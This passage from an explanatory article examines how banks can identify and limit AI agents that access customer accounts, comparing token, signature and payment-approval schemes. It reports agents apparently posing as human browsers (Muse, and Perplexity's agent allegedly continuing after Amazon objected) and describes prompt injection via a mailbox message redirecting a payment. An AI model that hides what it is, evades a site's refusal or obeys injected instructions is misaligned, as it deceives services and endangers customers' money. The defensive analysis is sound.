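| Pay a plumber by bank transfer | It can only prepare the details | The customer makes the payment |
| Move spare cash every night | No | A savings account elsewhere that pulls in the money |
| Replace a lost bank card | No | The customer contacts the bank |

Read-only access should satisfy people who mainly want advice, and there are probably many of them. Schwab reports only dozens of blocked logins a week from one agent, which also suggests that few customers insist on handing over their passwords. But Muse was new in October, and people may want their agents to do more once they trust them.

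Budgeting apps are a less reassuring precedent for agents because they mostly needed data, so their customers gave up little when tokens replaced passwords. A customer who wants an agent to pay her bills loses the main benefit if she switches to a read-only link. She may accept this for one payment to a plumber, since she can type in the details herself in a minute or two. Paying by hand is a bigger nuisance if she has twenty bills a month, or if a disability makes the bank's website hard to use.

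Read-only access will therefore probably stop most password sharing for now, but not among customers who want their agents to do more than read account data. These customers create the greatest risk because their agents can move money. Banks that offer them only read-only access will have to keep relying on detection.

A token could instead let an agent prepare a payment that the customer then approves in the bank's app, similar to how Scalable handles trades. The customer would avoid most of the typing but would still need to check the payee and amount.

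For routine transfers, the customer could approve limits instead of each payment. Britain's largest banks already have to let customers authorize an outside company to move money between the customers' own accounts, within per-payment and per-period limits that the bank enforces. An American version might let an agent move up to $500 a week into a savings account the customer had named. A hijacked agent could then move money at the wrong time, but couldn't send it to a stranger.

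Banks would also need to know who bears the loss when an agent misuses such a permission. According to Albu, US officials think the law may need clarifying on both this and how customers authorise autonomous systems to make transactions.

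## Proving which agent is calling

An access token shows that a customer approved a connection. When an agent logs in with the customer's password instead, the bank has no such evidence and has to guess which company operates the agent. The operator can identify itself by adding a cryptographic signature to the agent's requests.

Not every agent identifies itself when it could. *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (Loosemore, 2026) describes a test on a website Loosemore built for looking up British rubbish collection dates. The site has ordinary web pages and two interfaces meant for software. When a friend in the US asked Muse for his brother's collection dates, Muse used the web pages as a person would and did not declare that it was an agent. This was one visit to one site, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, similarly describes Muse's browser mode as simulating a person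 filling in a form.

### How a signed request works

The method uses a pair of keys, like a passkey, but the agent's operator, not the customer, holds the private key. Suppose the operator's website is agent.example and the agent requests the accounts page at bank.example.

1. The operator creates the two keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
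2. The operator's software chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the type of request, the bank's web address and the page. It adds the time, an expiry time and a random number that it will use only once.
3. It arranges all this in a standard text format and signs the text with the private key. The signature travels with the request, along with a list of the signed parts and the address of the operator's keys.
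4. The bank rebuilds the same text from the request it received. It fetches the public key, or uses a copy it has saved, and verifies the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the time limit has not passed and the random number is new, the bank knows which operator signed the request. It then applies its own policy for that operator.

In simplified form, the extra headers might look like this:

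```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent");
  created=1796083200; expires=1796083260; nonce="x81f";
  keyid="key-7"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:MEQCIB...:
```

The two long numbers are times, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. They are 60 seconds apart, so this signature is valid for one minute, starting at midnight UTC on 1 December 2026.

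If *m* is the text and *s* the signature, the operator computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

and the bank accepts the request only if Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) is true. Changing a single character of *m* makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new text without the private key.

The signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. In the example of the $900 transfer to a plumber, the payee and amount are in the body of the request, which the signature in the headers above does not cover. To protect them, the operator would also sign a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the body. The time limit and random number guard against someone finding an old signed request in a log and sending it again.

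Signing is easiest for a cloud agent, because its requests pass through the operator's servers. If the agent runs on the customer's laptop, the operator can't safely put its main private key there, since anyone who installed the program might extract the key and sign as the operator. The operator could give each installation its own key or sign requests on its servers, but both options take more work, and an open-source agent may have no operator to do either. Signatures are therefore likely to spread most slowly among agents that run in the customer's own browser, which are also the hardest for banks to detect.

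### How settled the standards are

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published the signing method in February 2024 as HTTP Message Signatures, or RFC 9421. The standard defines how to sign a request but not how a website finds an agent's key.

Web Bot Auth adds a standard place for bots and agents to publish their keys, a header that points to it and a label that marks the signature's purpose. The IETF formed a working group for it in 2025. OpenAI and Cloudflare, the web security company, began using the drafts before the standard was finished, so ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests in the academic tests of early 2026, when most of its competitors were not.

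Other proposals at the IETF cover more than a signature on a web request. Kavian proposes a way for an agent to enrol with a service and sign statements with its own key, whether or not a hosting platform holds that key. Singla proposes identities that don't depend on a central provider and would record who delegated what to whom. Both are individual drafts, which expire within six months unless updated. According to slides from an IETF meeting in July 2026, two existing groups are to handle agents' identity and authorisation, while a separate proposed group would work on how agents communicate. A bank that wants to accept agents that sign their requests can use RFC 9421 now, but may have to change the rest of its system later.

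### What six banks asked for

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and Capital One, published principles for shopping with AI agents. They warned that such agents could increase the risk of scams, fraud and data-privacy breaches, according to a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Revell (2026) adds in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that the banks feared agents could expose card details and weaken payment security.

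The first principle, which Loosemore quotes from the paper, is that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an AI agent is helping with it and who the agent is acting for. With a signature from the operator, the bank would know that an agent was present, but it would need something else to connect the agent to the customer.

The banks also want an auditable record linking the customer's instructions to the agent with the eventual payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such a record would help them tell whether the agent did what the customer asked.

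The paper is about shopping, not agents that log in to bank accounts, and it warns of risks rather than reporting losses. It may also have come late, since *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) notes that financial technology and payment companies were already building their own systems.

### Poppy

The best-known of these systems for personal agents is the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, which Meta and Sierra lead. Sierra's co-founder Bret Taylor also sits on OpenAI's board. The two companies announced Poppy on 6 October with partners including Instinct, Stripe, Shopify and Walmart, and released version 1.0 on 13 November, according to Sierra's *Bret Taylor*. Meta told Hong that Poppy was meant to show companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

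A company that uses Poppy publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file lists the permissions an agent can request and the address of the company's sign-in server. The agent checks that the server also lists the company's website, which prevents a site from presenting another company's sign-in server as its own. The customer then signs in on the company's own page and chooses whether the agent may view her account, make changes or both. The agent receives a short-lived signed token for the session, and the customer or the company can end its access at any time.

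The company decides how much to offer agents. The Personal Agent Protocol website gives the example of a hotel that lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the customer signs in, and requires her approval for a booking. The agent can also browse the company's ordinary website in the same session, with the customer's limits applied to each page. These limits could be useful to a bank, because a shared password doesn't carry them.

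With Poppy, the agent can still sign in with the customer's email address and password if the company allows it. A bank that wanted to end password sharing would have to turn this option off.

Version 1.0 also lacks the features that would help most with payments, which are signed approvals and payments tied to a particular approval. Both are still on the roadmap, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. The customer can show that she let the agent make changes, but Poppy doesn't yet give the bank a signed record that she approved paying this plumber $900.

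Poppy has been widely adopted since Loosemore's test. More than 100 companies are design partners, every Shopify shop publishes a Poppy file automatically, and Muse now looks for one on each site it visits. But when PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used them.

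*Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), an independent guide from poppy.md, lists PACT as a competitor to Poppy. The company Decagon launched PACT on the same day as Poppy to handle customer consent. The guide predicts that some of the many protocols will merge or fall out of use.

### Visa, Mastercard and signed instructions

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, Visa vets an agent, the agent signs its requests to shops' websites, and the shops verify the signatures. A label in the signature shows whether the agent is only browsing or ready to pay. The agent can also send details that help the shop recognise the customer.

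Mastercard's Agent Pay relies more on the card. Mastercard registers the agent and replaces the customer's card number with a token for that agent to use, within limits the customer sets. The token lets the bank that issued the card see that an agent is involved, which it may not otherwise know. Electronic Payments International reports that in some early trials, agents filled in checkout forms in a hidden browser, and the payments looked like ordinary online card purchases.

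The Spanish bank Santander and Mastercard announced a live pilot of Agent Pay in which an agent used real money to buy a T-shirt through the bank's normal payment systems, within preset limits and permissions. *The Agentic Shift*, a newsletter article from Trusted Agents, describes those limits as more important than the purchase. A single purchase shows that the parts can work together, but reveals little about how they would cope with fraud.

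Neither Visa's scheme nor Mastercard's lets an agent log in to a bank account. The agent sends Visa's signatures to the shop and uses Mastercard's token to pay for goods. An agent with Visa's approval could still need a password to read a customer's checking account.

AP2, a separate protocol that Google announced in September 2025, focuses on the customer's instruction. Under AP2, a payment is meant to rely on a statement the customer has signed, not on an interpretation of an AI model's output, because the model may misunderstand or make things up. The customer can sign the final basket and price if she is present, or sign limits in advance if she will be away, for example two concert tickets for no more than $200. The shop and the bank can then compare the payment with what she signed.

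Instructions that last for weeks are harder, because she might change her mind, or the agent might spend part of the budget and then carry on with the rest. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, published a draft framework on 1 September 2026 that focuses on cases where the customer's intent has to be managed over time. EMVCo invited comments until 30 September and described the draft as a basis for possible specifications.

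### Certificates for European payment firms

For years, banks in the European Union have used cryptography to identify outside companies. A 2015 law, the second Payment Services Directive, created licences for companies that read customers' accounts or start payments from them, and required banks to give those companies access.

A licensed company identifies itself with a qualified certificate, which a supervised provider issues after checking the company's details. The certificate lists the company's name, its authorisation number, the regulator that authorised it and the services it may offer. The company uses one kind of certificate to secure its connection to the bank and another to seal individual messages, so the bank can later prove which company sent them.

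The certificate doesn't prove that a customer agreed to anything. She normally gives her agreement by identifying herself to her own bank with two factors. For an online payment, European rules also tie her approval to the exact amount and payee. If a hijacked agent replaced the plumber's account number after she approved the payment, her approval would no longer be valid. If the agent replaced it before she approved, she would have to notice the change herself.

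The certificate names the licensed company, not the AI agent. If an agent's operator worked through a licensed payment firm, the bank might see only that firm. The bank would still know whom to ask when something went wrong and which regulator to complain to.

The US has no equivalent national licence for access to accounts, so an American bank has to decide for itself which companies to trust.

| Scheme | What it proves about the operator | What it proves about the customer's consent | What it proves about the particular action |
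|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator controls a certain key and website | Nothing | The operator signed the covered parts of the request |
| Poppy 1.0 | The agent identifies itself, and the company decides whether to allow it | She signed in and chose what kind of access to give | Signed approvals are still to come |
| Visa's protocol | Visa vetted the agent | The agent can pass on details about her | The agent is browsing or paying at this shop |
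| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard registered the agent | She let this agent use her card | The payment is within the token's limits |
| AP2 | Depends on how the parties identify each other | She signed an instruction | The payment can be checked against it |
| European certificates, with bank approval | A regulator authorised the company | She identified herself to her bank | She approved the amount and payee |

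The European system covers all three columns, mainly because the bank handles the approval itself. A US bank could do much of the same without new legislation by combining a signed request with a confirmation in its own app.

### Which banks take part

Mercury, which offers accounts to businesses and individuals, already lets agents do more than the largest US banks. Through Poppy, a customer's agent can check balances, review recent transactions and sort spending into categories. It can also request a transfer, which Mercury sends only after the request passes the account's approval rules, so a company could have its agent prepare payments and an employee approve them.

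Sierra also named Synchrony, a large issuer of store credit cards, among the companies using Poppy. PyTorchKR notes that in its part of the announcement, Synchrony describes only exploring how agents could consider its financing when they look for products, which does not yet involve access to an account.

Yang reports that some smaller banks are giving agents access while the biggest banks restrict it. A small bank can gain customers by being the one that works with Muse or Instinct. It also has fewer customers to lose, and if it gets little cheap funding from checking accounts, agents that move deposits may bring it money.

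There is no public sign that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi or Wells Fargo lets agents into accounts because the agents sign their requests. Some large banks may be preparing to do so. According to Beliūnas, some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design Meta's official way in, presumably Poppy. He also says big banks are negotiating to sell agents access. That part of his newsletter gives no names.

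Payment companies have been more prominent than banks in the work on standards. In August 2026 Visa and Mastercard joined an alliance on payments by agents (American Banker, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*). None of the alliance's 26 founding members is a large US retail bank. Consultant Richard Crone complained that Visa was serving the AI companies before its own banks and retailers (American Banker, *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*).

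### JPMorgan's change of approach to cards

PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reported on 13 November that the bank blocks agents from shopping with credit card numbers customers have given them. This extended its policy on passwords to cards. The bank can enforce either rule only against agents it recognises.

Less than four weeks later, JPMorgan was in talks with leading technology companies to build its cards into their AI agents. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to The Information's report of private talks, not to an announcement by the bank.

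The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reports that JPMorgan had not yet connected its cards directly to Muse or Instinct. Customers had to add a Chase card to a digital wallet such as Stripe's Link or give the agent the card number. With a direct connection, JPMorgan could require each agent to identify itself and issue it a separate card token. If one agent caused trouble, the bank could cancel that agent's token without replacing the customer's card.

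The talks are consistent with the November block. In both cases JPMorgan rejects credentials that a customer passes on, but it may accept an agent that comes through a channel the bank controls. The talks also show that the bank isn't opposed to agents spending customers' money.

Security is a good reason to allow purchases before transfers, because card payments are easier to dispute than many bank transfers and the bank can set a limit for each agent. JPMorgan also earns fees when customers use its cards, but loses deposits when an agent moves their savings elsewhere. The card talks fit both the security and the commercial explanations for the October restrictions.

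Demand for fully automatic shopping is still modest. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that only one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. Mastercard sells services for these payments, so it has no obvious reason to understate demand. In PYMNTS's research, 52% wanted to choose how they paid when an agent reached the checkout on a $300 purchase.

### Signed agents can still do harm

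A valid signature on the $900 transfer would show the bank which operator's agent sent it, but not whether the customer wanted the payment. If a message in her mailbox had hijacked the agent, an attack called prompt injection, the operator's servers would still sign the request to pay the attacker's account. Even an agent from a well-known company can send such a request, because Meta acknowledges that prompt injection remains unsolved, according to The Rundown AI's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition*.

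If a thief gives a stolen bank password to a popular assistant, the assistant's requests carry the same operator's signature as they would for the real customer. The bank therefore shouldn't accept that signature in place of the customer's own sign-in.

An intruder who stole an operator's private key could sign requests as that operator until the operator withdrew the key. Banks that had saved the matching public key would then need to delete it quickly.

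Signatures are still useful after something goes wrong, because the bank knows which company to ask for records. If a faulty update made one product repeat payments, the bank could refuse that operator's requests within minutes without blocking other agents. The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that banks could also use the agent's identity token, its transaction history and the user's original instruction in their fraud checks. An agent that has paid the same electricity company for a year would then look less suspicious than a new one that adds three payees in its first hour.

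Dishonest operators won't sign their agents' logins. At the invented bank from earlier, agents make 5,000 of the 10 million daily logins. Suppose operators sign 4,000 of those, and criminals run 50 of the other 1,000. A strict detector catches 80% of unsigned agents and wrongly flags 0.01% of people.

| | Before agents sign | After 4,000 sign |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged | 4,000 | 800 |
| People wrongly flagged | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
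| Share of alarms that are agents | 80% | 44% |
| Criminals' agents flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Share of alarms that are criminals' agents | 0.8% | 2.2% |

The bank has far fewer alarms to investigate, and each is more likely to involve a criminal. But it still misses ten of the 50 agents run by criminals and flags as many innocent people as before. Most alarms are now about people, so a bank that treated every unsigned suspect as a criminal would mostly punish its own customers.

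Signing becomes more useful as more operators adopt it. If nearly all honest operators signed their agents' requests, a bank could reasonably be stricter with an unsigned session that it was sure came from an agent. It could not be stricter with every unsigned session, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity tested whether a company can refuse an agent that its customer has sent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can use a customer's Amazon account to shop for her. Amazon sued in federal court in California on 4 November 2025, alleging that Perplexity disguised the agent's visits as ordinary Chrome browsing and kept sending the agent after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity argued that the agent acted for the user with her permission and should have the same access she had.

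In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agent from customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court paused the order later that month while it considered Perplexity's request. Neither of these early decisions settled whether Perplexity had broken the law.

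The judge's distinction matters to banks because "unauthorised" is ambiguous in the same way in their own dispute. If other courts adopt the distinction, a bank that has clearly refused an agent could have a claim against its operator even though the customer shared her password. The customer's payment could still be authorised under Regulation E, because that depends on whether she gave authority for the transfer.

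The reasoning also gives companies like Perplexity an incentive not to identify their agents. A signature would have answered Amazon's complaint about disguise, but it would have made the agent easier to block without giving Perplexity permission to enter.

Loosemore notes that Amazon gave a similar public reason for blocking Muse, which was that Muse did not identify itself. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, so a good test of that reason would be whether Amazon admits a rival's agent that identifies itself.

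### Who decides which agents to trust

Critics can make the same point about banks. Once agents identify themselves, a bank can draw up a list of approved operators and leave out those that threaten its business. It might admit an agent that buys groceries with the bank's credit card but exclude one that looks for better savings rates elsewhere. Large operators could also benefit, because a company like Meta can afford lawyers, security audits and a contract with every major bank, while a two-person company probably can't.

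An open standard doesn't prevent this. Under Poppy, each company still chooses which agents to allow. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that the money around a free standard tends to go to those who set the default permissions, see the sessions and decide who can connect. Most customers will accept the defaults, so whoever sets them has a lot of influence. He advises businesses to ask who governs the standard, whether the default terms can change without notice, and whether uncertified agents can still reach their business.

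Banks can reasonably reply that they have to protect customers' money, and that a signature proves only that someone controls a key. A criminal can register a website and publish a key in an afternoon, so somebody has to check who the operator is, how it stores customers' data and whether it can repay them if its agent makes a mistake. Without an approval list, a bank would have to admit anyone who signed or refuse everyone.

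This justifies a list, but not letting a bank exclude competitors without giving a reason. A bank could publish its security requirements, tell operators why it rejected them and let them appeal. It could also apply lighter rules to less risky access, so a small company could read a balance with a customer's consent before it qualified to prepare payments.

Another option is to take part of the decision away from the banks. In Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), Bank of England staff ask whether a central body should require agents to have an identity, much as regulators require banks to identify their customers. Europe's licences already work somewhat like this. A regulator decides which companies qualify, and a bank can refuse a licensed company access only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access.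 The bank must report those reasons to the regulator.

A licence would also make it more expensive for small developers to enter the market, and it would do little for a customer who runs a free agent on her own laptop. Her bank might reasonably let her register the agent's key herself, use the agent to view her accounts, and approve each payment on her phone. The bank would not need to trust the developer much, because the agent could not send money without her approval.
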